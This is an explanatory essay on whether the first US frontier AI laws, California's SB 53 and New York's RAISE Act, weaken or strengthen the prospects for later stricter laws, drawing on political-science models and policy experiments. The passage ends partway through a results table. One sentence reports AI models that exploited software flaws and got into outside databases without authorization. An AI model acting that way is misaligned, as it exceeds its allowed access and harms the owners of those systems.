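# Do the first frontier AI laws make later ones less likely? Legislative fatigue and the "already regulated" argument

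## The first frontier AI laws and the claim that they slow down later ones

California and New York have the first American laws aimed specifically at catastrophic risks from the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed the first in September 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the second that December. New York amended its law in March 2026. Both laws require the largest AI companies to publish how they manage these risks and to report serious incidents to the state. Neither law sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release.

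Some people who want stricter rules worry that these laws use up the political will for anything stronger. Others expect a modest first law to make a stricter second one easier to pass, and AI companies that fought the California bill seem to have expected the same. Anyone who wants binding limits therefore has to decide whether to back a weak bill or hold out for a better one.

### What the two laws require

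California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called by its bill number, SB 53. It applies to frontier developers, companies that train general-purpose models using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and most of its duties fall on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts that group at about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

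The enacted text of SB 53, posted on GovBuddy's bill-tracking page, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

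A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces that risk. The framework must address ten topics, including the security of unreleased models and the company's internal use of them. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results with each new model. Roughly every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. It must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, to the same office within 15 days, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if it sees an imminent risk to life. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

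New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now follows California's text closely. Governor Hochul signed it subject to a chapter amendment, a change that New York's governor and legislature agree on as a condition of the signature and enact soon afterwards. The amendment removed the bill's ban on releasing models that pose unreasonable risks. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, describe New York as falling "neatly into alignment" with California. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026).

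The differences that remain are mostly administrative. Under the amended text from the New York State Senate (2026), developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also file a statement naming their main owners, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the cost of a new office inside the Department of Financial Services. Penalties reach $3 million for repeat violations. New York has no counterpart to California's whistleblower protections. The New York office can write rules and can consider new reporting and publication duties without another vote in the legislature, but it does not appear to have the power to set a safety standard. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

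Neither law tests whether a company's framework is good enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group that favors regulation, points out that a company could legally publish a framework that in effect admits it does almost nothing. A company can also drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new version of its framework. Neither law requires an audit by an independent third party. The framework must describe how the company uses outside evaluators, but the company doesn't have to hire them every year.

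SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act are therefore transparency-only laws, which require developers to make disclosures, file reports and follow their own stated practices. A substantive mandate is a legal duty that goes further, such as a duty to undergo an outside audit, meet a safety standard before release or have a shutdown capability.

### The veto that led to disclosure

California came close to enacting a substantive mandate a year earlier. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit safety plans to the attorney general, accept liability for harm their models caused, and keep the ability to turn those models off. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) adds that the bill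 would have prohibited deploying models that failed defined safety tests.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, that smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous, and that this gap could leave the public with "a false sense of security." He also wanted a rule based more firmly on evidence, but agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

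After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned a report on frontier AI from a working group of academics. In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around its recommendations (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*), and Newsom signed the bill a year to the day after the veto. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributed the emphasis on transparency in that year's state bills partly to the fight over SB 1047. Winshell's (2025) *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that industry pressure also weakened SB 53 itself. The working group had recommended more than disclosure. Its report, in a passage quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls transparency "insufficient" without independent verification.

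In his veto message, Newsom warned of a false sense of security, which is close to the worry that people now have about SB 53. SB 53 also has the feature he objected to, a threshold that covers only the largest models.

### The fatigue claim

The claim is that passing a transparency-only law makes lawmakers less likely to pass a substantive mandate on the same subject in the following years than if the first law had failed. Legislative fatigue is a convenient name for this effect, in which the earlier law makes lawmakers less willing to introduce, advance or pass further bills. Three separate mechanisms could produce it.

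In the settled-issue effect, lawmakers or voters hear that the state has an AI safety law, conclude that somebody has dealt with the problem, and stop pressing. In the "already regulated" argument, opponents tell a committee that a proposed rule is unnecessary because an existing law covers the same ground. This can work even on a legislator who thinks the problem is far from solved, if duplication looks wasteful. The attention shift requires nobody to change their mind. Committee time is short, and a legislature that has passed one bill on frontier models may turn to chatbots or data centers.

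Very few people argue the whole claim outright. Stanford Law School's commentary comes close. It says that a law like SB 53 would not have prevented Chernobyl but would have created "an appearance of regulatory oversight," which is the premise of the settled-issue effect. But it does not conclude that this appearance would keep lawmakers from doing more, and it calls the law "a start, but not the destination."

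*Is this the Ceiling or the Beginning?*, an article by Nebhnani, a student assistant at Georgetown University's Massive Data Institute, asks whether disclosure rules will become a ceiling that pacifies critics and protects the status quo. Nebhnani urges that first steps become a beginning "rather than a ceiling," but most of the proposed remedy concerns enforcement. Nebhnani wants state offices to have enough technical staff to check what companies send them and act on it. A state could do this and never pass a second law, so the article is only partly about legislative fatigue.

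The plainest version of the claim appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, while a draft of SB 53 still required audits from 2030. (The enacted text does not.) The worry was that once an audit rule was on the books, however distant its start date, lawmakers would lose interest in an earlier one. Miles Kodama replied that there was no obvious reason why SB 53 should make an audit law less likely outside California. Both views were guesses, but Kodama's reply shows that the claim could be about fatigue in California's legislature or about fatigue elsewhere. For a California law to reduce interest among legislators in Illinois or Congress, they would have to hear about it, and it would have to reassure people it does not bind.

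Americans for Responsible Innovation has a related fear, that a federal copy of SB 53 could lock in a weak standard. It argues that state legislatures such as California's pass hundreds of bills a year and can revise a law fairly easily, whereas Congress can take years to amend a statute even when most members agree on the change. This argument depends on how hard federal law is to amend, so it would hold even if no member of Congress lost interest in the issue.

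The California Governor's Office said in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that the law "fills this gap" left by federal inaction, which suggests that the job is finished. But Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough." Nobody in particular seems to have championed the attention-shift argument in the debate over these laws. It comes from general knowledge of how legislatures work.

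### The foothold view

The opposing view is that a first law makes later ones easier to pass. It supplies legal definitions that a later bill can borrow, an office with staff, reports about what goes wrong, and sponsors who have shown that the subject can win votes. *What are the theories of change behind SB53 and the RAISE act?*, a forum discussion, opens with the observation that neither law will do much by itself and that "starting small and working your way up is a classic political strategy." According to one reply, the laws establish large training runs as a thing to regulate and catastrophic risk as the reason, and the benefit comes later, on the demanding condition that someone builds auditing good enough to support stricter rules.

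Legislators who sponsor such bills tend to talk this way. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored RAISE, said in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) that it "sets a new floor." SB 53 also leaves a little room for later changes, with a finding that smaller companies' models may one day require "additional legislation" and a yearly review of the law's definitions. Both provisions concern whom the law covers, and neither commits anyone to heavier duties.

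*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to put SB 53 into practice, makes the most developed case that a first law can help later ones. Ziosi and colleagues argue that acting early risks "entrenching ineffective policies," while waiting leaves the public exposed. They present SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma, because the state should first make companies produce evidence and then use it to legislate. SB 53, they write, "will not, and should not, be the final chapter." Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the co-authors, also co-led the working group behind the law, so he is not a disinterested party. In warning about entrenchment, the co-authors also concede that a first law can get in the way of a better one.

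Some opponents of regulation also hold the foothold view, but they fear the later laws rather than hope for them. Albergotti (2025) wrote in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that AI companies opposed the modest SB 53 as the first step down a slippery slope. OpenAI warned lawmakers against creating the "CEQA of AI innovation." CEQA, the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, began as a seemingly simple requirement and, according to Albergotti, became a source of endless litigation over building. The companies' resistance is mild evidence against the fatigue claim, because a firm that expected a weak law to shield it from a strong one would have had a reason to welcome the weak law. But firms also resist laws because compliance costs money, and Anthropic, which is as exposed to stricter rules as any other company, endorsed the bill.

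*California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, describes another route to stronger laws. If the reports required by a transparency-only law turn into routine paperwork, the disappointment could push legislators "toward heavier tools."

### What would count as evidence

The claim is hard to test because nobody can observe a California without SB 53. A stronger bill that fails there might have failed anyway, and one that passes might have passed sooner if SB 53 didn't exist. An article in Lawfare makes an equally untestable claim for the other side, that if bills like RAISE and SB 1047 fail, the likely result is worse law or none. California offers one example, since SB 1047 did fail and within a year the state had a weaker law, SB 53. This is only slight evidence against holding out for a better law, because the same governor vetoed the first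 bill and signed the second.

One version of the foothold view, in which disclosure produces evidence and that evidence leads to new laws, has also had little time to succeed or fail. SB 53 is fourteen months old, and the first public summary of the incidents that companies report under it is not due until January 2027. New York's attorney general set up a unit to enforce the RAISE Act only in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and the act has yet to take effect.

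Several other causes could stop a second bill, and each could be mistaken for fatigue. One is federal pressure. MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* noted that a proposal for preemption, meaning a federal bar on states making their own AI rules, was back before Congress when SB 53 reached Newsom. Albergotti reported that the White House saw the bill as a further reason to push for preemption. If a first state law provokes preemption, it does make later state laws less likely, but by alarming its opponents, even if its supporters have not tired.

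Lobbying also affects whether later bills pass. Gounardes's office said technology firms spent millions of dollars against RAISE, and they would presumably spend similar sums against a second bill whether or not a first had passed. Governors matter a great deal as well. Hochul reportedly threatened to veto RAISE unless the legislature accepted changes, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. By September 2026, she was saying that New York could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A governor's change of mind could outweigh any effect of the earlier law, in either direction.

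Many bills would fail even without legislative fatigue. Nebhnani counts 33 privacy and AI bills introduced in California in 2025, of which 11 became law, so two in three failed in a year that began with no frontier AI law on the books. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an audit bill has a two-in-three chance of failing without fatigue and a four-in-five chance with it. One failure is then only 1.2 times as likely with fatigue as without it, which is almost no evidence. Five failures in a row are about 2.5 times as likely, but only if the bills fail independently, which they rarely do when they face the same lobbyists and the same governor. A bill that passes is stronger evidence, because passage is about 1.7 times as likely without fatigue as with it.

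Comparing states that have a first law with states that have none is of limited help, because the two groups differed from the start. States that legislate first probably have the most appetite for regulation, which would also produce later laws and make the foothold view look stronger than it is. A weak first law is also a sign of strong opposition. The same opposition would block the next bill, which would exaggerate the support for the fatigue claim. In Munoz (2025), *California's AI Transparency Law 'Best We Could Hope For' in Current Climate*, Hamid Ekbia of Syracuse University blamed the "current anti-regulatory climate" for the modesty of SB 53. A climate like that would hold back a second law even if the first had no effect.

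The better tests look for evidence specific to each mechanism. If the settled-issue effect is real, people who learn that a law exists should become less willing to support a stronger one, which an experiment can check. The "already regulated" argument should appear in letters and testimony that cite SB 53 or RAISE by name. Opponents use whatever argument is available, so its appearance alone doesn't show that it had an effect. The evidence is stronger if lawmakers then drop or narrow the bill for that reason. If attention has shifted, frontier AI bills and hearings should decline while those on other AI subjects increase, and the decline should be steeper in states that have a first law. AI laws are too new to study over a long period, but older statutes on other subjects can be studied that way.

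Stronger measures have followed the first laws. Illinois enacted an audit requirement in July 2026, and KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports a December package with safety standards and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. These measures are evidence against the strongest form of the fatigue claim, that legislators drop the subject after passing a first law. They are weaker evidence against the milder claim that a first law delays or weakens later ones, because the technology changed over the same months. Ziosi and colleagues describe models that found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without authorization. Such incidents can act as focusing events, sudden and visible warnings that put a subject back on the agenda, and they may have increased demand for regulation more than any earlier law reduced it.

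## What political theory predicts after a first law

Political scientists and economists have built several general models of what happens after a government first acts on a problem, with school budgets, defense spending and pollution in mind rather than AI. Some predict that a weak first law will hold back a stronger one, and others predict that it will help. They also differ on whether the obstacle to a second bill would be a governor's veto, public opinion, the advocates' budget or the committee calendar. The strictness scores, campaign costs and probabilities in the examples below are invented.

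### A better fallback for the governor

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies local referendums on public spending, such as votes on a school budget. One body, the agenda setter, writes the proposal, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending is set at a fallback level, the status quo, which the setter doesn't control. Voters will therefore approve more spending than they would like if they like the fallback even less.

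Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to spend as much as possible on replacing an old bridge. If the old bridge is in terrible shape, voters will approve an extravagant new one. If it is tolerable, they will approve only a cheaper one, and if it is good enough, they will approve nothing. Romer and Rosenthal prove more generally that as long as the fallback is below what the median voter wants, raising it never increases the spending that voters approve and often reduces it. An agency that wants a large budget may therefore prefer a low fallback.

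A legislature can take the place of the highway department, and a governor the place of the voters. Each law has a score for strictness, with no law at 0. The legislature's ideal is a law at 60, which includes audits, and the governor's ideal is 35. Each prefers the option nearer their own ideal. With no law in place, the status quo is 35 points from the governor's ideal. The governor therefore vetoes a bill at 80, which is 45 points away, but signs a bill at 30, which is 5 points away.

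Suppose the legislature then passes an audit bill at 60, which is 25 points from the governor's ideal. Before the first law, the governor would have signed it, because having no law is 35 points from that ideal. With the law at 30 in place, the governor vetoes it, because the existing law is only 5 points away. Nobody has tired of legislating or changed their mind, but the outcome looks like legislative fatigue. The governor could also honestly argue that AI is "already regulated", since existing law supplies most of what the governor wants.

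The strictest bill that this governor will sign is as far above 35 as the existing law is below it. That makes the limit 70 with no law, 60 with a law at 10, 50 with a law at 20 and 40 with a law at 30. On this account, a first law blocks a stricter successor when it comes close to satisfying the governor, and an almost empty one has little effect. Even with a law at 30, the legislature can still get it raised to 40, but after that the governor will sign nothing stricter.

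If events move the governor's ideal above 45, halfway between 30 and 60, the governor signs the audit bill. If the governor's ideal is below 30, the audit bill would have failed even without the first law. So in this example the first law changes the outcome only if the governor's ideal is between 30 and 45. That range is fairly narrow, but a governor who vetoes a strong bill and signs a weak one could easily be in it.

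*Pivotal Politics*, Krehbiel's 1998 book about Congress, applies similar reasoning to a process in which more people can block a bill. In the sequence given in slides from the University of Georgia, the median legislator proposes a bill, a filibuster may kill it, the president signs or vetoes it, and legislators may override the veto. Some existing policies are safe because any change would make someone who can block it worse off. In the example above, with only a governor and a legislature, any law between 35 and 60 is safe. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on Krehbiel's book, a moderate status quo is hard to change.

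Krehbiel argues that gridlock is normal even when one party controls both branches. This applies to California and New York, where Democrats hold the governorship and both houses. Legislators could override a veto of the audit bill only if the required supermajority preferred the bill to the existing law.

The model fits AI legislation awkwardly, because a legislature that knew the governor's ideal was 35 would have sent the governor a bill at 60 in the first place and got what it wanted. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the setter knows what voters will accept, and they consider only one vote. If the legislature ends up with a weak law and a blocked successor, either it misjudged the governor or the governor became more willing to regulate after signing the first law. Both are plausible. In the second case, the legislature gave up nothing by passing the first law, which became an obstacle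 only when the governor's position changed.

The single scale may also be wrong, because it treats an audit as more of the same thing as disclosure. A governor might think audits are worth having only once companies have published something to audit, in which case the first law would make the second more attractive. New York is also a poor fit because its legislature can't make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The governor can negotiate chapter amendments instead of accepting or rejecting the legislature's text.

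Romer and Rosenthal proposed to test their model in Oregon, where a formula tied each school district's fallback budget to what it had spent in 1916. The model predicts that, other things equal, districts with generous budgets in 1916 would spend less decades later. Oregon suited the test because a historical accident had set the fallback. A comparison of states with and without frontier AI laws lacks this advantage, because each state chose whether to have one.

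### The public as a thermostat

Governors and legislators also pay attention to what voters want, and a first law may change that. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared the public to a thermostat, which calls for heat when a room is colder than its setting and stops when the room is warm enough. In his model:

*demand for more policy = preferred level of policy − current level of policy*

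Demand for more regulation can fall because people want less than before or because the government has done more. Wlezien notes that people answer survey questions relative to the actual or perceived level of current policy. The perceived level is the important one for an obscure law.

Suppose the public's preferred strictness is 50. With no law, demand for more regulation is 50. If a first law with a strictness of 30 passes and people judge it accurately, demand falls to 20. If they take "AI safety law" to mean that the state checks models before release, they may rate the law's strictness at 45, and demand falls to 5. If they rate it at 55, demand is −5, meaning they think the state has gone too far. If they have never heard of the law, demand stays at 50.

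The settled-issue effect therefore has two parts. The fall in demand from 50 to 20 is a reasonable response to a real law, and the further fall from 20 to 5 comes from a mistake about what the law does. Telling people that neither California nor New York sets a safety standard would reverse only the second fall. Demand can also rise because preferences change. If an alarming incident lifts the preferred level from 50 to 70, demand is 25 even among people who overrate the law at 45, compared with 20 before the incident among people who judged the law accurately.

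Wlezien tested the model on American surveys that asked whether the government was spending too much, too little or about the right amount. He measured net support for more spending as the share answering "too little" minus the share answering "too much", and checked whether it fell when Congress appropriated more money. For defense between 1977 and 1991, each extra 1% in appropriations after inflation went with a drop of about 2.7 percentage points in net support, after allowing for changes in how Americans felt about the Soviet Union. This is a large effect, but it is based on 15 yearly observations.

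The effect was much weaker for social programs, at about 0.18 points for each 1%. People also responded to total social spending rather than to each program's budget, with welfare a partial exception. The model did not work reliably for crime, foreign aid or space exploration. Wlezien's explanation is that people respond to policy only where information about it reaches them.

Frontier AI law is probably more like space exploration than defense, since few people can have a clear idea of what SB 53 requires, so the thermostatic response would be weak. But the result for social programs suggests that people may have only a rough sense of whether the government is regulating AI. If so, laws on chatbots or deepfakes could reduce demand for frontier rules as much as a frontier law would.

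The public in Wlezien's data reacted to appropriations rather than to the later spending. If the same is true of regulation, demand for stronger AI rules would fall when a governor signs a bill, before anyone can tell whether the law works. People would probably learn of the law through news coverage. Stuart Soroka and Wlezien report in a Niskanen Center interview, *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), that television and newspapers give a good signal of the direction of national policy, and that the public as a whole responds, including people who follow politics less closely. State laws get less coverage than national ones, so the public presumably got a weaker signal about SB 53.

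The thermostatic model may also not apply to AI safety. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, by Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, argues that the model describes partisan issues, which make up most of what pollsters ask about, but that opinion follows a long trend where society's values are changing. If concern about AI is such a trend, one modest law would barely interrupt it.

### Buying off the campaign

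Advocacy groups, unlike most voters, ask legislators for audit bills, and they have to decide whether another campaign is worth the money. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modeled this decision for pollution. In their model, companies clean up voluntarily so that environmental groups no longer find it worthwhile to lobby for a law. This resembles a firm keeping a competitor out of its market, except that the companies deter their opponents by making them better off. Maxwell and colleagues measured the threat of regulation by membership in conservation groups, and found that companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals when that threat grew.

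The same calculation works if the modest improvement comes from a law. Suppose a strong law is worth 100 to advocates, and a campaign for it costs 30 and has a 40% chance of success. The expected gain is 40, so the campaign is worth running. Then a weak law passes and delivers 40 of the 100. A 40% chance of winning the remaining 60 is worth 24, which is less than the campaign costs. The advocates stop, although they still want the strong law and their chance of winning it hasn't changed. Any first law that delivered more than 25 would have had this effect.

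The advocates may still have made a reasonable bargain. The weak law gives them 40 for certain, while fighting offered an expected 40 minus a cost of 30, or 10. Maxwell and colleagues show that self-regulation can, under certain conditions, leave everyone better off once the costs of political campaigning are included.

But the bargain is good only if the weak law achieves as much as the advocates think. Suppose a transparency-only law is actually worth 10. The remaining 90 is then worth 36 in expectation, and the campaign should continue. Advocates who overrate the law at 40 will stop anyway and give up an expected net gain of 6. The public loses more, because it would have shared the expected 36 without paying for the campaign. This seems the more worrying case for AI, because it is hard to know how much of the risk a published safety framework removes.

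In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (*Regulation*, 2003), Thomas Lyon, who co-developed the model, writes that such a strategy, when coordinated across an industry, can persuade politicians and the public that the most urgent problems "have already been solved" and that further effort belongs elsewhere. His example is Responsible Care, a program of voluntary safety and environmental commitments. American chemical manufacturers created it after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. One of its main aims was to forestall government intervention.

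Lyon also points out that activists who don't fight keep the resources they would have spent. They can return if the industry's efforts prove inadequate, and may hope to build on those efforts to get something stronger. In the example above, the campaign becomes worthwhile again if its chance of success rises past 50% or its cost falls below 24. A serious incident could raise the chance of success, and a first law might lower the cost by supplying ready-made definitions and experienced sponsors. So the model predicts a pause whose length depends on events.

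The model fits SB 53 imperfectly. The chemical companies acted voluntarily, whereas the legislature imposed SB 53 over the objections of some AI companies. That difference doesn't matter to an advocate considering a second campaign, who cares about what the law delivers rather than who offered it. It matters more that the model assumes a single group of advocates with a fixed budget. If a first success attracts new donors and organizations, total campaigning can grow even while some of the original groups move on.

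A weak measure can also follow the defeat of a strong one without having caused it. In Lyon's account, the Clinton administration proposed energy taxes early in 1993, met fierce resistance and gave them up by June, then launched a set of voluntary climate programs later that year. Supporters of the taxes had already lost by then, so the programs were not needed to placate them.

### When attention moves on

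In the models so far, people keep thinking about the subject. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972), an essay on the environment, argues that they usually don't. Experts may worry about a problem for years before a dramatic event alarms the public and makes people confident that the government can solve it quickly. People gradually realize how much a solution would cost and who would have to pay. Some get discouraged, some avoid thinking about the problem and some get bored, and by then another subject is usually causing alarm. The original problem then gets only occasional attention for a long time, often without being solved.

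Interest in this cycle fades because of costs and boredom, whether or not the legislature has passed a law. This makes the fatigue claim hard to test, since legislatures tend to pass first laws when interest is high and has more room to fall than to rise. A decline in frontier AI bills after SB 53 would look the same whether or not the law caused it. Even a steeper decline in states with a law could reflect greater initial interest there.

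Downs thought only some problems go through the cycle, and that these generally have three features. Most people don't suffer from the problem, it arises from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it isn't exciting in itself, or no longer is. Catastrophic AI risk has the first two features. Hardly anyone suffers from it before a catastrophe happens, and the companies and customers who benefit from powerful models are numerous and influential. The third is doubtful, because new models keep arriving and each can prompt a new warning. The subject may therefore stay interesting for longer than smog did.

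Attention is scarce inside government too. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (2010, first edition 1993), Jones and Baumgartner studied issues such as nuclear power, smoking and auto safety, and found long stretches of stability broken by bursts of rapid change. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (2006), Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues trace this pattern to limits on how much a government can consider at once. Communities of specialists can make small adjustments to thousands of subjects at once, but Congress and the president can take up only a few prominent subjects at a time, and large changes usually happen at that level.

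Their example of a burst is federal crime policy. In the late 1960s, press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings on crime all rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The three measures of attention then stopped moving together, and crime policy returned to the specialists. The big increase in spending came after the first major law, so passing a law does not necessarily end a burst.

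A small loss of urgency can have a large effect when legislators have little time. A committee might have room for ten AI bills and take up the ten its members consider most urgent, the last of which scores 6 out of 10 for urgency. An audit bill that would have scored 8 and received a hearing might score only 5 after a first law passes, so the committee doesn't take it up. The members still think the bill is fairly important, and no opponent has had to argue against it. This is the simplest form of the attention shift, and it would leave almost no trace in testimony or votes.

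Each of the fifty state legislatures has its own limited agenda space, so California's committee calendar can be full while Illinois's is open. Baumgartner and colleagues note that a movement blocked in one part of the American system can succeed in another, and that states can act on problems that haven't reached the national agenda. Limited agenda space therefore gives some reason to expect fatigue within a state, but very little reason to expect it to spread to other states.

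### Ways a first law could lead to a second

Downs noticed that governments may create agencies and programs while public interest in a problem is high, and that these "almost always persist" after the public has moved on. Problems that have been through the cycle therefore tend to get more attention than those that haven't.

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) checked this against 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions of US federal organizations between 1933 and 1982. Most policy areas had a clear peak decade. In the areas where the data allowed a comparison, including defense, welfare and transportation, activity averaged 66% higher after the peak than before it. New organizations also continued to appear at a higher rate, so the extra activity didn't come only from replacing or abolishing old ones.

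This counts against the idea that governments act once and lose interest. It doesn't show that they got stricter, because merging or abolishing offices counts as activity. Federal agencies are also very different from state AI laws.

Political scientists use the term policy feedback for the ways a policy changes later politics. Peters and Hogwood describe several. When a subject comes up a second time, nobody has to establish that it is the government's business. There is already an organization mainly concerned with it, whose staff have jobs to protect, and outside groups may have a right to be consulted. Baumgartner and colleagues also describe a bandwagon effect, in which a modest change can amplify later ones. New York's AI office fits Peters and Hogwood's description fairly well, since it has its own staff and funding and can consider new reporting duties.

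An office can also resist change. Jones and Baumgartner call it a policy monopoly when a small group of insiders controls a subject, supported by an attractive public image and the claim that outsiders don't understand the technical questions. An AI office whose work is collecting disclosures, mainly from a handful of large developers, could become one. Its staff might come to see disclosure as the sensible way to handle AI and audits as an intrusion. Jones and Baumgartner find that policy monopolies can last for decades but can also collapse quickly once a new understanding of the subject brings in new participants. The policy monopoly over nuclear power collapsed after opponents replaced its image of progress with one of danger.

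The details of a first law can determine who will want a second. According to Lyon, the George W. Bush administration promised companies credit for early cuts in greenhouse gas emissions if Congress ever imposed mandatory limits. The credits would be worthless without a mandatory law, so every company that earned them had a reason to want one. Neither SB 53 nor RAISE contains anything similar. The nearest equivalent would be a provision that gave companies credit toward future audit requirements if they hired outside auditors now.

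A first law might also lead to a second by producing evidence, as Ziosi and colleagues hope SB 53 will. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30% chance that the companies' safety practices are dangerously poor, and would vote for audits if that chance exceeded 50%. The required reports have a 60% chance of revealing something alarming if practices are poor, and a 15% chance if they are good. By Bayes' rule, an alarming report raises the legislator's estimate from 30% to about 63%, so the legislator votes for audits. A reassuring report lowers it to about 17%.

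Disclosure therefore spreads opinion out without raising support for regulation on average, and whether that helps depends on where opinion started. This legislator was going to vote no, so information can only help the audit bill. A legislator whose estimate began at 60% was going to vote yes and might change their mind after a reassuring report. It also matters that companies write the reports themselves. If poor practices produce an alarming report only 20% of the time, such a report raises the first legislator's estimate to just 36%, and the legislator still votes no. Legislators learn most from disclosures when somebody checks them, and the second law is supposed to provide those checks.

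Regulated companies may want more regulation if it hurts their competitors. Lyon's example is DuPont, the leading producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and propellants that damage the ozone layer. By the 1970s its patents had expired and profit margins were low. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to halve production by 1999. After stronger evidence of ozone damage appeared in March 1988, DuPont volunteered to stop production by 1999, and in June 1990 governments tightened the agreement to a full phase-out by 2000. DuPont had a substantial lead in CFC substitutes and gained more than anyone from the change. Its promise also showed regulators that a phase-out was affordable, and Lyon thinks the promise was more credible than lobbying would have been.

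A weak agreement led to a strong one in three years, with help from DuPont, the largest company it covered. But DuPont had something to sell. A company that merely complies with SB 53 has a reason to want the same duties for rivals below the revenue threshold or developers in other states, but no obvious reason to want heavier duties for itself. Companies would push for stricter rules only if they could meet them more cheaply than their rivals. A developer that already pays for thorough outside audits might be in that position.

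### What each model would lead one to observe

Several of these processes could operate at once. A governor may be satisfied with the first law while the office it created asks for more powers, and the effect on later laws would depend on which influence was stronger. None of the theories predicts the size of its effect on AI legislation, so the table lists only the signs that would support or weaken each explanation.

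| Model | What one would observe after a transparency-only law | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Better fallback | Stricter bills pass the legislature but meet a veto, or shrink to small amendments. A governor with different views unblocks them. | The governor signs a much stricter bill with no visible change of view. |
| Public as thermostat | Support for more rules falls among people who learn of the law, and falls most among those who overrate it. | Support holds steady or rises among people who know about the law. |
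| Buying off the campaign | Advocates spend less and seek fewer bills until the odds improve or the cost falls. | Advocates campaign harder after the first law, at the same odds and cost. |
| Issue-attention cycle | Coverage, hearings and bills decline in states with and without a first law. | Interest keeps growing for years, or falls only where a law passed. |
| Limited agenda space | Frontier bills lose hearings to other subjects, most of all in states with a first law. | Frontier bills keep their share of hearings in those states. |
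| Policy feedback | The new office and the groups around it seek wider powers, and later bills build on the first law. | The office and the companies it oversees defend disclosure as sufficient. |
| Learning from disclosure | Stricter bills follow alarming reports and cite them. | Alarming reports change nothing, or stricter laws pass without using them. |
| Binding rivals | Covered companies lobby to extend their duties to competitors, and those with cheaper compliance support stricter ones. | Covered companies oppose both wider and stricter rules. |

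## Experiments and surveys on whether a modest measure weakens support for a stronger one

Experiments can test whether people relax once a government has done something about a problem. Researchers describe a modest measure to one group but not to another, then ask both groups whether they support a stricter one. Several teams have done this with environmental policy. Some found large drops in support for the stricter measure, and others found almost none. Nobody appears to have run the same test with an AI law, so the evidence on AI comes mainly from opinion polls.

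### A carbon tax and a weaker alternative

The most useful experiments presented participants with a carbon tax and a much weaker policy. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities described a tax of $40 per ton of carbon and a nudge, a policy that steers people without forcing them. Under the nudge, electricity companies would enroll customers in renewable energy plans, and customers could opt out.

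In the first of six experiments, 201 people imagined that they were policymakers. Half could pass the tax or do nothing. The other half could pass the tax, the nudge, both or neither. The tax was backed by 70% of the first group but only 55% of the second.

Two later experiments instead varied the order of the decisions. Some participants decided on the nudge before the tax, which is closer to what happens when a legislature passes a weak law and takes up a stronger one later. Others decided on the tax first. The researchers also tested retirement savings, where the nudge was automatic enrollment in a pension plan and the stronger policy was an expansion of Social Security.

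The table shows support for the stronger policy in each comparison. An asterisk marks a difference that is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Participants compared | Stronger policy | Weaker measure | Support when the weaker measure was absent or came second | Support when it was available or came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 online | Carbon tax | Green energy default | 70% | 55% |
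| 401 online | Carbon tax | Green energy default | 72% | 63%* |
| 399 online | Carbon tax, with its costs spelled out | Green energy default | 46% | 38%* |
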